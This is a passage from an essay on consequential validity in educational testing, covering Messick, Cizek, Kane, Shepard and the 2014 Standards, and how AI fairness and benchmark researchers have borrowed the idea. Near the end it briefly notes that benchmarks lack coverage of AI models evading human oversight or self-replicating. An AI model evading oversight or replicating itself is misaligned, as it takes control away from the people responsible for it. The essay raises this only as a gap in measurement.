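Cizek allows that outcomes occasionally reveal something about what scores mean. He illustrates this with an experiment that the industrial psychologist Robert Guion described in 1980. Men and women packed golf balls into cartons from an assembly line, and the experimenters judged them on speed. The line was very close to the packers. This suited the women, who had shorter arms on average, but the men were too cramped to move quickly, and more of them failed.

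The scores support the conclusion that the women packed faster than the men at that distance, but not that the women were better at packing, because arm length affected the scores and isn't part of the construct "packing speed". Cizek accepts the men's failure rate as evidence that the experimenters specified the construct badly, but adds that it doesn't make the narrower conclusion any less accurate. In his view, people who talk about consequential validity seldom mean evidence like this, and usually mean effects on policy or society that are unrelated to the meaning of the scores.

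The concession does little to weaken Cizek's position on the definition of validity. A higher failure rate among men is a pattern in the scores, visible before any man loses a job over it, and Cizek's own list of validity evidence includes comparisons between the average scores of men and women. The example hardly involves a consequence of use. A clearer case would be a factory that hired packers by this test, where the men it turned away went to a rival with more room and packed as fast as anybody. This outcome would come from using the scores, and it would count against their meaning for the same reason the failure rate did.

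Some outcomes are harder to classify as matters of accuracy or use. Cizek counts the rates of false positives and false negatives as consequences of testing, and so as evidence about use. Yet how often a high PSA reading comes from a man without cancer is what Mehrens meant by accuracy. Both can be right if accuracy covers how many errors a test makes and use covers how many errors people should tolerate. But a tester who treats error rates only as evidence about use leaves out evidence about accuracy.

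The concession weakens Cizek's position more in practice. Nobody knows in advance which outcomes will expose a flaw in the construct, so testers have to examine many that turn out to be irrelevant, and keep doing so after the test is in use. Cizek agrees that validation never finishes, and his procedure allows information from actual use to count for or against the meaning of the scores. His view is therefore very close to the restricted reading of Messick, on which harm counts against validity only if it exposes a flaw in the measure. Both views lead to the same conclusion about the golf-ball packers, and on both the algebra test would be sound even if the college's remedial course were poor. Cizek would also call the college's use of the test unjustified.

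Cizek and this restricted reading of Messick still disagree about how often outcomes bear on what scores mean. Cizek says they rarely do, whereas Messick expected hidden flaws in every test. If Messick is right, a tester who studies outcomes only to decide about use will often overlook faults in the scores. Neither of them offers a count, and Cizek supports "rare" with a single example that was 36 years old when he used it. Cizek's framework is incompatible with the strong reading of Messick, under which the poor remedial course is a validity problem.

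### What people hear in the word "valid"

Newton and Baird introduced a second special issue on the subject in 2016, and reported that none of its contributors denied that somebody must evaluate the use of scores as well as their meaning. They disagreed about whether the word "validity" should cover both. Newton and Stuart Shaw thought the dispute was mostly about words and had no logically correct answer. Cizek thought the broad definition was incoherent and that better labelling alone would not fix it. Another contributor, Stephen Sireci, objected that the narrow view lets testers validate useless tests. Cizek called this a straw man. His procedure would stop a useless test before anybody used it, but the test would still count as valid.

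Shepard thinks the choice of the word "valid" is a serious matter. She argues that physicists can define a technical term however they like, but testers took an everyday word and taught it to judges, parents and school officials, who use it when they decide about people's education and jobs. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for better jobs. The tests put Black employees at a disadvantage, and the company had no evidence that the scores were related to job performance. The court's opinion required employers to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". On the narrow view, the company might have had a valid test of intelligence and an unjustified use for it, and the court could have reached the same result. But Shepard thinks most people who hear "valid" take it to mean that a test is adequate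 for its purpose, so it would be a "bait-and-switch" to call a test valid and mean only that it measures what its name suggests.

She has little evidence about what most people think. She cites the number of web pages that mention test validity and the traffic to a Wikipedia entry, which gave the narrow definition first and the *Standards* definition second. She calls her conclusion a fair bet. Another contributor, Daniel Koretz, observed that the public may not understand the broad definition despite years of being taught it. Newton and Baird add that she appeals only to what North American courts and citizens have learned.

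Even so, the risk she describes falls mainly on people outside the profession. Specialists know that a test valid in Cizek's sense still needs a separate judgment about its use, but a school board that reads "valid" in a publisher's brochure may not.

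## The use-centred view: validity as an argument for a particular use

On the use-centred view, a publisher who calls a test valid for some purpose must give reasons to think the scores suit that purpose. Michael Kane developed a method for stating and checking those reasons.

*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) began with the practical complaint that testers had plenty of advice on how to collect each kind of evidence but very little on which kind to collect. Of the 25 standards in the validity chapter of the 1985 *Standards*, 16 dealt with comparing scores to an outside criterion, but the chapter gave little help in deciding when a test needed that comparison. Testers with small budgets therefore had good reason to gather whatever evidence was easiest to get. Kane compared them to passengers on a plane that is making excellent time but has lost its radio and compass.

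### From score to decision

Kane treats the interpretation of a score as an argument. The score is the premise, and the conclusion is a statement or decision about the student. He called this chain of reasoning the interpretive argument in 1990 and later, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, the interpretation/use argument. Validation is a second argument, in which the tester weighs the evidence for and against the first.

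In Kane's algebra placement example, the college makes four inferences. The table groups eight assumptions by inference. Seven come from Kane's 1992 list, and the one about the cutoff score comes from his 1990 version of the example. The last column gives a way to check each assumption.

| Inference | What the college assumes | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| From these answers to a dependable score | Other questions, days and markers would have given much the same result | Test the same students again with different questions |
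| From the score to skill in algebra | The questions cover the algebra that calculus uses, and nothing else, such as reading speed, distorts the marks | Compare the questions with the calculus syllabus, and the marks with students' work on longer problems |
| From skill to readiness for calculus | Calculus requires this algebra, the cutoff is in the right place, and the college can measure success in calculus | Let some low scorers take calculus and see how they do |
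| From readiness to a place on a course | The remedial course teaches the missing algebra, and strong students would gain little from it | Compare calculus results with and without the remedial course, for weak and strong students |

People make the first inference so often that they rarely notice it. When a teacher says that John got 60 on the placement test, she doesn't add that he took it on May 6 in auditorium B and that Professor Jones marked it. She assumes that none of this affected his score. Kane argues that testers can check such assumptions only after writing them down. He adds that faulty arguments about scores usually fail because of a hidden assumption, since errors of logic are easier to spot.

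The assumption that strong students would gain little from the remedial course is easy to overlook because nobody proposes to send them there. In an invented example, 40 percent of low scorers and 75 percent of high scorers pass calculus if they go straight in, and the remedial course raises the low scorers' rate to 60 percent. If it would also raise the high scorers' rate to 95 percent, both groups gain 20 points, so the algebra mark doesn't identify who benefits more and the college might as well send everybody. If the high scorers would only reach 76 percent, the mark does separate the students who need the course from those who don't. The test predicts success in calculus equally well in both cases, so the correlation between algebra marks and calculus grades doesn't distinguish between them. The college needs to show that the benefit of the course depends on the student's aptitude, which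 Kane, borrowing a term, calls an "aptitude-treatment interaction". A college that always follows its placement rule can't find this out, because no strong student ever takes the remedial course.

Kane advises testers to put their effort into the most doubtful assumptions. He likens the work to conjecture and refutation in science. The tester first builds a plausible argument, mostly by analysis, and then looks for data that could refute it. Shepard, in a 1993 review, applies this to the algebra test and argues that no number of studies showing that the questions cover the right skills can make up for a lack of evidence about the remedial course.

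American community colleges had this problem on a large scale. *Assessing Developmental Assessment* (2011) reports that more than half of their new students ended up in remedial education in at least one subject, mainly because of placement scores, and that recent research had found no evidence that this improved their results. It adds that the fault may lie in the tests as well as the teaching. Comparing students who were placed in remedial education with students who weren't cannot show which is at fault, as Shepard concedes about studies of this type. She still thinks nobody should promise students that a test will lead to better instruction until there is evidence that it does.

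### Claimed benefits

The success of the remedial course is both a consequence of using the test and a premise in Kane's argument. On the use-centred view, consequences enter validity when someone justifies the testing by a benefit, because that benefit then needs evidence like any other premise. Kane doesn't have to show, as Messick tried to, that outcomes are part of what a score means.

The evidence required depends on how much the testers claim. The validity chapter of the 2014 *Standards* gives the example of a school district that tests children before kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. If the district claims only that high scorers do better on important kindergarten tasks, it can support this by following the children's progress. If it claims that the screening is best for the children, that evidence is not enough, because the low scorers may gain the most from kindergarten.

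Schools in the United States were making the larger claim without the evidence. Shepard reported in 1993 that schools widely used readiness tests to hold children back a year, although comparative studies had found that the extra year brought no academic benefit and some emotional harm. Researchers had treated those studies as evidence about programme effects, and nobody had counted them as evidence against the tests. One of the tests, the Gesell School Readiness Screening Test, was supposed to measure "developmental maturity", which suggests that a child with a low score only needs time. Yet its scores correlated almost as strongly with an intelligence test (0.61) as with a set of developmental tasks (0.64). If a low score partly reflects what a child has had the chance to learn, waiting another year may be the wrong treatment.

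The testing specialist Scott Marion puts the rule briefly: "If you claim it, you need to evaluate it." In the Center for Assessment's *Face It*, he applies it to through-year assessments, which combine several tests taken during the year into one annual result. More than a dozen states were considering or building such systems, partly on the promise that teachers could use the interim results to adjust their lessons. Marion had not seen the evidence for many of the claims made for them. Anyone promising help with lessons would need to show, for example, that the reports are detailed enough to guide a lesson and that teachers can understand them. The makers of an ordinary end-of-year test do not, or at least should not, promise this help, so they don't need to provide this evidence.

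The rule has a loophole, since a publisher can reduce the evidence it needs by claiming less. This is reasonable up to a point, because a modest claim needs less support, but it becomes a problem when buyers expect much more than the publisher claims. Under the 2014 *Standards*, a user who goes beyond the developer's supported uses is responsible for the evidence. Shepard also asks what a testing practice does besides what its supporters claim, and wants testers to look at how people actually use the scores.

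The SAT, the American college admission test, shows why use matters. Women earned higher college grades on average than their SAT scores predicted. Most colleges used scores and school grades only to sort applicants roughly into likely, possible and unlikely before considering other things, so the error did limited damage. But when a scholarship programme ranked candidates strictly by score, the same error could deny women awards that their later work would have justified. Shepard accepts the SAT for college selection, but not if colleges simply admit the highest scorers in order.

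She also limits what counts as a validity question. The price of a test does not count, and neither does whether a school district can afford enough computers to give it online. It is a validity question if pupils who read and write well get low marks because they are unused to the computer, just as it was when kindergarten children lacked the coordination to fill in answer bubbles with a pencil. Pure choices between values are also outside validity. Validation cannot settle whether every high-school student should follow an academic curriculum, though it can settle whether a remedial placement helped the students who got it. Testers do not have to investigate every possible side effect. They can start with those that researchers have already found in similar tests, such as schools spending more time on tested subjects.

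Kane includes more in the validity argument than Shepard does. His 1990 sketch of the algebra case assumes that a placement system is better than a calculus course flexible enough for everyone, and that preventing failures is worth the cost of the testing and the extra course. Shepard keeps that kind of expense out of validity. Under the 2014 *Standards*, costs belong to the later decision about whether to give a test whose validity evidence is already sufficient. Supporters of the use-centred view agree that a claimed benefit counts, but they disagree about where the argument for a use ends.

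### Two court cases and a panel

Shepard traces the emphasis on use to the civil rights movement, when American schools and employers were using tests to sort and segregate people. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the power company used intelligence tests but could not support the inference from intelligence to job performance. Shepard argues that such rulings made testing experts rethink their definition of validity, because a good measure of an attribute was no longer enough to defend a decision.

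*Larry P. v. Riles* concerned the claim of benefit. California schools used IQ tests to put children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", then the official term. The school district argued that Black children with IQ scores below 75 could not benefit from ordinary lessons and would be better off in the special classes. In 1972 a federal district court barred the schools from placing Black pupils this way. The judge noted that Black children were far more over-represented in the special classes in California, where IQ tests were the main means of placement, than in states that relied on achievement tests and teachers' evaluations. This comparison made the district's case harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that the tests were biased, since the states may have differed in other ways. The judge also accepted that a wrong placement did a child irreparable injury, because the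 classes taught social skills and grooming more than academic subjects and other children ridiculed those who attended.

On Shepard's reading, the test might have been a valid measure of intelligence in some other setting, but it was not valid for deciding which children could learn in an ordinary classroom. The court's reasoning, as she reports it, fits nearly as well with the older idea that validity is only accuracy. Much of it concerned racial bias and mistaken placements, and a critic who holds that idea would object to both.

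The clearer precedent is the 1982 panel that Messick helped to lead. The National Research Council had asked it why boys and children from minorities were over-represented in these classes. The panel first asked why over-representation was a problem, since being placed in the classes more often would be an advantage if they helped children. It therefore gave limited space to the IQ tests and much more to research on what happened to children in separate classes. The findings were mixed and showed no clear benefit, so the panel put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to place a child in a separate class.

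The panel recommended assessment in two stages. The school would first examine the child's lessons and try other reasonable ways of teaching. Only a child who still failed to learn would go on to individual testing, which would include medical, behavioural and academic measures as well as tests of cognitive functioning. Writing about this in 1984, Messick said it was not enough for IQ tests to predict who would do badly in an ordinary class. Schools also had to show that children with low scores needed and benefited from teaching that ordinary classes could not provide without harming the other pupils. The panel thought tests of reading comprehension or everyday behaviour might be more useful than IQ tests, but by its standard these would not be valid for placement either if the placements did not benefit the children.

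A later report from the National Academies set out three standards for using a test: appropriate measurement, appropriate attribution of cause and appropriate treatment. For a child with a low reading score, these would mean that the score reflects how well she reads, the school is right about why it is low, and what the school does next helps her.

### The 2014 *Standards*

The committee that wrote the 2014 edition of the *Standards* kept the consensus definition, which ties validity to proposed uses. It describes five sources of evidence, which it presents as kinds of evidence for a single validity:

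- test content: whether the questions represent the subject matter, often in the judgement of experts;
- response processes: whether people answer in the way the construct implies, for example by reasoning about a mathematical problem instead of applying a memorised routine;
- internal structure: whether the answers to different questions relate to each other as the theory predicts;
- relations to other variables: whether scores agree with other measures of the same attribute and predict what they should;
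- consequences of testing: whether the claimed benefits appear, and whether unintended effects reveal a fault in the interpretation.

A tester does not need all five sources of evidence for every test. The claims behind a particular use determine the evidence it requires, which is Kane's principle. The chapter's example is a mathematics test for entry to an advanced course, and its list of propositions closely resembles Kane's.

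The committee treats unintended harm differently from missing benefits. Such harm bears on validity only if testers can trace it to a source of invalidity, such as construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. Suppose an employment test leads a company to hire fewer people from one group. If the groups differ in a skill the job requires, the difference in hiring doesn't count against the interpretation. It does count if the test demands sophisticated reading for a job that needs only basic literacy, or if the test omits a relevant skill on which the groups differ less and which the company could easily have tested. The chapter also describes a personality test that predicts performance but strikes applicants as an invasion of privacy. One employer may drop the test for that reason and another may keep it, but the applicants' dislike has no bearing on what the scores predict.

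So a missing benefit counts because somebody claimed the benefit, while a harm counts only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement. These rules can conflict. In the kindergarten example, a district that claims the screening is best for children implies that it does them no serious harm, so serious harm is evidence against the claim even if the scores are accurate. Whether the harm belongs to validity therefore depends partly on how the district words its claim.

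Readers of the *Standards* disagree about how consequences bear on validity. A set of briefing slides from the American Educational Research Association, *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, listed the clearer role of consequences among the improvements in the 2014 edition. Two years later, Newton and Baird reported that Kane took the *Standards* to treat consequences as indicators of validity, whereas Stephen Sireci took them to require evidence that using a test does more good than harm. Kurt Geisinger, who also endorsed the official definition, kept validity narrow and put the wider considerations under "utility". Newton and Shaw called the text quite ambiguous about the role of consequences. The chapter's rule for harm is clear enough, and I think the ambiguity comes from the claims about benefits, which can be as broad as the person making them likes.

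A new edition of the *Standards* is in preparation. AERA, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) named the committee in June 2024, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). Respondents to a survey reported in Zahner, Steedle and colleagues' *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* wanted the new edition to cover AI and machine learning and to deal with fairness throughout. NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists an April 2026 session on the revised Foundations chapters, the part that contained the validity chapter in the 2014 edition.

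The fifth edition of NCME's *Educational Measurement*, the handbook in which Messick published his 1989 chapter, came out in December 2025 with a validity chapter by Marion and Suzanne Lane. Marion wrote beforehand that he and Lane argue directly that the consequences of testing are central to evaluating validity. He added that some measurement professionals still resist this, and he compared the way they pore over the older texts to lawyers debating the Bill of Rights.

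### Facts and values

Newton and Shaw regard the scientific and the ethical evaluation of a test as separate tasks. They would like the profession to agree on a precise meaning for "validity" and to use other terms for the rest. They describe supporters of the broad definition as thinking it insufficient, or even irresponsible, to judge a test from a purely scientific perspective.

Shepard rejects the description because she thinks there is no purely scientific perspective to judge from. Testers make value choices when they name and define a construct, decide who reviews the questions, choose the people whose results set the norms, and decide which differences between groups to remove from the scores. She draws on the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Kenneth Howe to argue that nobody can separate these choices from the scientific work. Newton and Shaw had earlier labelled a position close to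 hers "moderate". She declined the label because distinguishing a moderate from a liberal on their scheme already requires separating science from ethics.

The General Aptitude Test Battery is the best case for her argument. The panel that studied it could choose between two definitions of bias. The battery passed the first, under which a test is unbiased if people with the same score do equally well in the job, whatever their group. If anything, it slightly overestimated how well Black workers would do. It failed the second, under which people who do the job equally well must have the same chance of selection, so the panel recommended adjusting scores. Neither result came from a statistical error. The choice between the definitions depends on whether someone cares more about what a score predicts or about fair chances for capable workers.

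Newton and Shaw reasonably reply that once a researcher has picked a definition, whether the battery meets it is a matter of fact, and someone who prefers the other definition can check the same numbers. Shepard's examples show that values shape the questions testers ask, but not that values decide the answers. In 1993 she said herself that scientific facts are distinguishable from value judgements, and that science is distinct from politics and moral philosophy "at the extremes". But her argument still rules out having the tester establish validity without any ethical judgement and a policymaker add the ethics afterwards. A tester who reports that the battery is unbiased has already chosen between the applicants' interests and the employers', perhaps without noticing.

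### Where the view parts from Messick

Kane, Shepard and the *Standards* committee agree with Messick on a good deal. They apply validity to interpretations and uses of scores, they treat it as one concept that draws on several kinds of evidence, and the committee's 2014 rule for unintended harm is almost the same as his. Shepard wrote in 1993 that she accepted the substance of his arguments and objected only to how his four-cell matrix presented them. In 2016 she called the matrix a mistake. Messick meant its cells to overlap, but Cizek could use its columns to separate interpretation from use, and Newton and Shaw could use its rows to separate evidence from ethics. Shepard would start with the claims made for a particular use and investigate together everything those claims depend on.

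The difference is substantive, because Messick demanded more evidence than the 2014 *Standards* do. In 1988 he objected that the *Standards* of the time allowed a tester to get by with a single kind of evidence if it seemed to suit the purpose, and he meant his six aspects to apply to every test. Under the 2014 *Standards*, a claim that a test covers a school curriculum may need no evidence that the marks predict anything. Shepard thinks Messick's stricter standard has a drawback, because testers who believe the task is endless conclude that a little evidence of any kind will do.

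They also differ over which outcomes count. In 1989 Messick wanted all the results of testing appraised, intended or not. The use-centred view counts the results somebody has claimed and the side effects that threaten those claims. Shepard asks what a testing practice does besides its stated aim, which brings her closer to Messick than Kane's method requires.

Messick differs most clearly from Kane and Shepard in the case of the college with a sound algebra test and a poor remedial course. Messick's 1984 remarks on special classes show that he wanted evidence of benefit before schools placed children by their scores, but his later writing leaves open whether the college's use of the test would be invalid. For Kane and Shepard, the scores are not valid for placement, however well they reflect algebra, because the claim that the placement helps students is false. On their view, the college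 could make the scores valid for placement by hiring better teachers for the remedial course, without changing the test.

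## How AI researchers have taken up Messick's idea

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought construct validity into research on whether software treats people fairly. They thought computer scientists too readily mistook a number for the thing it stands for. A program that rates a defendant's "risk of recidivism" may actually predict arrests, and one meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs may predict the cost of their care. They argued that many of the harms fairness researchers had described result directly from such mismatches.

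Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Six concern the measurements themselves and what they help to explain, namely whether they look plausible (face validity), cover the whole construct (content), agree with other measures of it (convergent), stay distinct from measures of other things (discriminant), predict related facts (predictive) and support known hypotheses (hypothesis validity). The seventh, consequential validity, means "identifying and evaluating the consequences of using the measurements". Jacobs and Wallach credit it to Messick and give his reason, that the values at stake in the consequences both come from the construct's meaning and contribute to it. They add their own rule that nobody should use the measurements in a context where doing so would compromise values "we wish to uphold".

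Messick counted a harm against a score's validity only if the harm came from a flaw in the measurement. Jacobs and Wallach do not require this, although most of their examples would meet his condition. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within one month. A claimant whose employer paid her £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits because the system measured her income badly. An American program picked patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, and only 18 percent of the patients it picked were Black. Black patients had much lower medical costs than white patients with comparable needs, so the costs partly reflected access to care. School districts have dismissed teachers over scores from the kind of model that gave one experienced New York teacher 6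 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

Jacobs and Wallach's simplest example is harder to classify. A designer sets a kitchen countertop by the client's standing height, and the client, who uses a wheelchair, cannot reach it. The measurement is accurate. By Messick's rule, the harm counts against it only if the designer was trying to find the height at which the client can work, which standing height does not capture. By Jacobs and Wallach's rule, the use is unacceptable either way. Cizek would also call the use unjustified, but he would not call the measurement invalid. Jacobs and Wallach's rule is enough to reject the design, but it does not show whether the designer measured the wrong thing.

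### Software as the test and as the test-taker

In nearly all of these examples, the software does the job of a test. COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten, and a court can interpret that score much as a college interprets an algebra mark. The program affects defendants only through people's use of its scores, so Messick's theory applies with hardly any change.

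A fairness score for COMPAS describes the program, not the people it scores, and the consequences of that fairness score are whatever courts, companies or regulators do after reading it. Researchers who apply the phrase "consequential validity" to audit metrics therefore have to decide again which consequences they mean.

Jacobs and Wallach apply consequential validity to fairness, which they call an essentially contested construct because people disagree about what it is as well as how to calculate it. They say a fairness metric that leaves out justice would probably do little to remedy historical wrongs, and that this threatens its consequential validity. On the use-centred view, that failure counts against the metric's validity only if somebody claimed it would remedy those wrongs. They also warn that when auditors don't know people's race or gender, inferring it from other data is likely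 to do harm. They describe this harm as a consequence of using the inferred categories. But in a fairness audit the measurement itself causes the harm, because misclassifying someone's gender can hurt them whatever the fairness score is.

In her solo paper *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs went further and argued that a narrow definition of fairness can make inequities worse "simply by labeling inequitable outcomes as 'fair'". She compared this to a company that defines "employee quality" as past salary, which builds existing pay gaps between men and women into its idea of a good employee. People who hear that a system is fair may expect justice or dignity, while the metric covers only one kind of equality. If the label stops them from objecting, they are harmed by the gap between the construct named and the construct measured. Under Messick's rule, this harm would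 count as construct underrepresentation.

Jacobs argues for this but does not report a case in which the label had that effect. She also describes Messick's reasoning differently than he did. In her account, he argues that consequences belong to validity because the way people define a measure changes the world it describes. Messick mostly argued that what happens in the world can show testers they have misread the score.

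### Seven lenses and five forms

Wallach and colleagues extended the seven aspects, which they call lenses, to chatbots and other generative AI. They distinguish the broad idea somebody wants to measure, an explicit definition of it, the instruments, and the resulting numbers. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, a team might choose to cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It would then list patterns such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, have annotators count them in a chatbot's output, and add up the counts. A reader with a disability might point out that the list omits, for example, calling disabled people "inspirational".

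Writing down the definition lets people who can't read the code dispute it. The lenses then help to locate faults. If the counts disagree with another measure of the same thing, or fail to predict what they should, Wallach and colleagues infer that something is wrong with the definition, the instruments or both.

They draw no such inference under consequential validity. They define it as concern with "the consequences of measurement", including the consequences of every stage of the work, and call it the "widest-ranging lens of validity". The table sorts the consequences in their example by cause and applies Messick's rule to each.

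| Consequence | Cause | Does it count under Messick's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the groups feel excluded because nobody consulted them about the definition | The work of measuring | Only if the definition lacks something they would have added |
| Annotators burn out, or read distressing text for unfair pay | The work of measuring | Only if it makes their labels worse |
| Groups that the team did not choose get less attention | The choice of construct | Yes, if the team presents the score as covering demeaning text in general |
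| A company uses the scores to suppress text that users wanted | Use of the scores | Yes, if the measure mistakes harmless text for demeaning text; otherwise it is a question of policy |

Messick's matrix does have a place for costs such as annotators' pay, under utility. But pay would then bear on whether the measurement is worth making, and he did not list it among the consequences of using a score. Treating all four rows alike also obscures the fact that they call for different remedies. A team that learns of the burnout should pay and support its annotators better, whereas a team that learns it has left out a group should change the measure or rename the score.

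In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recognise five forms of validity: content, criterion, construct, external (whether results hold in other settings) and consequential. They explain consequential validity in three ways. In their overview of terms, it concerns whether an evaluation considers the "real-world impact of test interpretation and use", for example whether a focus on olympiad mathematics narrows AI research. This is close to Messick's meaning. In their history of AI evaluation, they define it as "whether model deployment leads to desirable outcomes", which is an effect of the system. When they apply the framework, they use it to mean whether the outcomes of decisions based on an assessment "align with its intended purpose", which is close to the use-centred view.

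The gloss about deployment gives the wrong answer when a company ignores an accurate evaluation. Suppose an auditor correctly reports that a hiring program rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men, and the company deploys the program anyway. The deployment has bad outcomes, so under this gloss the evaluation would lack consequential validity, although the auditor measured the right thing and reported it accurately.

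Salaudeen and colleagues' own example of harm fits Messick better. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a company takes a high score as proof of general reasoning ability, it may replace human workers with software that cannot do their jobs. The score covers much less than the company thinks, so the harm exposes a faulty interpretation. If the questions cover the subjects well, Salaudeen and colleagues would accept the score as evidence for a narrower claim, such as that the model can answer specialist multiple-choice questions. They attach validity to claims, as Kane and Shepard do, and this part of their framework transfers easily.

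Salaudeen and colleagues refuse to unite the five forms of validity under construct validity. They follow the education researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that a unified concept obscures differences between the uses of tests. If olympiad results reliably predict results on a linear algebra exam, a university can use them to predict exam results without knowing whether they reflect reasoning or pattern recognition. Messick objected to separate types of validity because he thought testers would pick the convenient ones. Salaudeen and colleagues partly guard against this with a report card that grades each claim on all five forms. But their instructions for choosing evidence deal mainly with the four forms other than consequential validity, which they discuss briefly at the end.

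None of these four accounts of consequential validity includes Messick's statement that harm does not by itself make a use invalid, although Salaudeen and colleagues cite the 1995 article that contains it. Salaudeen and colleagues come closest when they list the policy harm that results "if flawed assessments influence high-stakes decisions".

### Messick without the consequences

Other AI researchers have borrowed from Messick but left consequences out of validity. In *Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) base their framework for judging language-generation metrics on his unified theory, but they develop only construct validity and agreement with a measure that researchers already trust. They applied the framework to three experts' ratings of summaries written by 17 models. Different experts' ratings of coherence correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, but a single expert's ratings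 of coherence and relevance, supposedly separate qualities, sometimes correlated at 0.65 to 0.71. The experts may have been judging much the same quality under both names, and an automatic metric trained on their ratings could reproduce the confusion. Xiao and colleagues found this problem without examining how anyone used the scores.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) designed an impact metric for cases where every employer rejects the same people, a harm that no single company can see. They divide the share of people whom all the employers reject by the share expected if the rejections were independent. If two employers each reject half of all applicants, 25 percent would be rejected by both by chance. If 40 percent are in fact rejected by both, the metric is 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6. Bommasani and colleagues cite Messick when they check that the metric is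 related to measures of similar constructs and distinct from measures of different ones. In their experiments it had little or no correlation with accuracy, as they intended.

Bommasani and colleagues discuss the consequences of using their metric under limitations. They warn that companies that optimise it directly might only be "ethics-washing", which means looking ethical without being so. Suppose two employers each raise their rejection rate from 50 to 60 percent, and the same 40 percent of applicants are still rejected by both. Chance alone would now produce 36 percent instead of 25, so the metric, which divides the actual share by the expected share, improves from 1.6 to about 1.1. Nobody who was shut out gains anything, and more people are rejected by one of the two employers. Bommasani and colleagues divide by the expected share on purpose, to separate repeated rejection of the same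 people from high rejection rates in general, and the metric is sound for that construct. Anyone who reads it as a measure of how many people are locked out of work has changed the construct, and under Messick's rule the resulting harm would count against that reading.

Recent work on benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, is similarly divided. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses all seven of Jacobs and Wallach's aspects to examine language models that grade other models' output. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on AI agents, focuses on construct validity and lists content, criterion, convergent and discriminant evidence, but not consequences. It still identifies a gap with serious consequences for policy, citing an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities named under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant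 coverage, 61.6 percent dealt with models' tendency to make things up, and none dealt with evading human oversight or with self-replication. A regulator who relied on these benchmarks would learn nothing about either danger. This favours the narrow view, because researchers found the omission by reading the questions, before any harm revealed it.

The consequences of using a metric can also be a reason to validate it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether 56 benchmarks correlate strongly with others meant to measure similar things and weakly with those meant to measure different things. This requires expensive data on many models, and the paper justifies the expense by the influence of benchmarks on regulation and on the direction of AI development.

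### Consequences as conditions on a decision

The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give consequences a more exact place in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which adapts Kane's method to machine learning. They write the logic as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply an inference I. The more ambitious the inference, the more assumptions it needs.

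For example, researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, using new pictures. Models did 11 to 14 percent worse on the new set than on the original, but their ranking stayed the same. The benchmark therefore supports the inference that one model classifies images better than another, but not that a model will make the same share of errors on other pictures.

Freiesleben and Zezulka set further conditions for acting on a score according to a fixed rule, such as using the model with the best weather forecasts to plan the electricity supply. They require the rule to reflect how useful the possible actions are for the goal, to be fair across subgroups and to have no undesirable systemic effects compared with alternative rules. They take all three conditions from Kane. Their example of a systemic effect is standardised testing that changes what schools teach.

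Messick's rule does not limit these conditions, so a systemic harm can rule out a decision even if the scores are accurate. But Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that rejecting a use "in a given context" does not necessarily undermine what the score means. For the college with a sound algebra test and a poor remedial course, they could accept the marks as evidence of algebra and reject the placement rule. Cizek would reach the same verdict, but he would treat rejecting the rule as a matter of justification of use, while they consider the evaluation of consequences an essential part of validity analysis. Like Messick, they compare a proposed use with its alternatives. Without that comparison, almost any decision would fail, since almost every rule has some bad effect.

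Freiesleben and Zezulka think consequences also matter to interpretation, but only by setting how much evidence it needs. In a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models that used survey data to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff in the family. One possible conclusion is that nobody can predict such outcomes. If that is wrong, governments may give up on predictions that would have made their policies more effective. If officials instead trust the predictions too much, they may waste money and harm the people they mean to help. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that weighing these errors requires value judgements, and they conclude only that predictions from the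 data usually available will probably be poor. Messick had made a similar point in 1998 about how much imperfection in a measure is acceptable.

### How far an audit metric resembles a test

Freiesleben and Zezulka explicitly defend applying methods from testing to AI models. They compare the models to test-takers, the examples in the benchmark to questions, and the performance figure to a test score. Both they and Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving models tests designed for people. The method of checking what a score supports should carry over instead.

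The best argument for extending Messick's theory to audits is that his reasons apply beyond school tests. He thought consequences mattered because tests measure constructs that people dispute, because the names of those constructs carry values, and because institutions act on the scores. All three reasons hold for many AI metrics. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they measured or none at all. "Fair" and "safe" are words of praise, as "intelligent" is. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of the models classified as riskiest face many more obligations. A misleading name on an audit metric can therefore hurt people, just as a misleading name on a school test can hurt a pupil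 whom the school misjudges.

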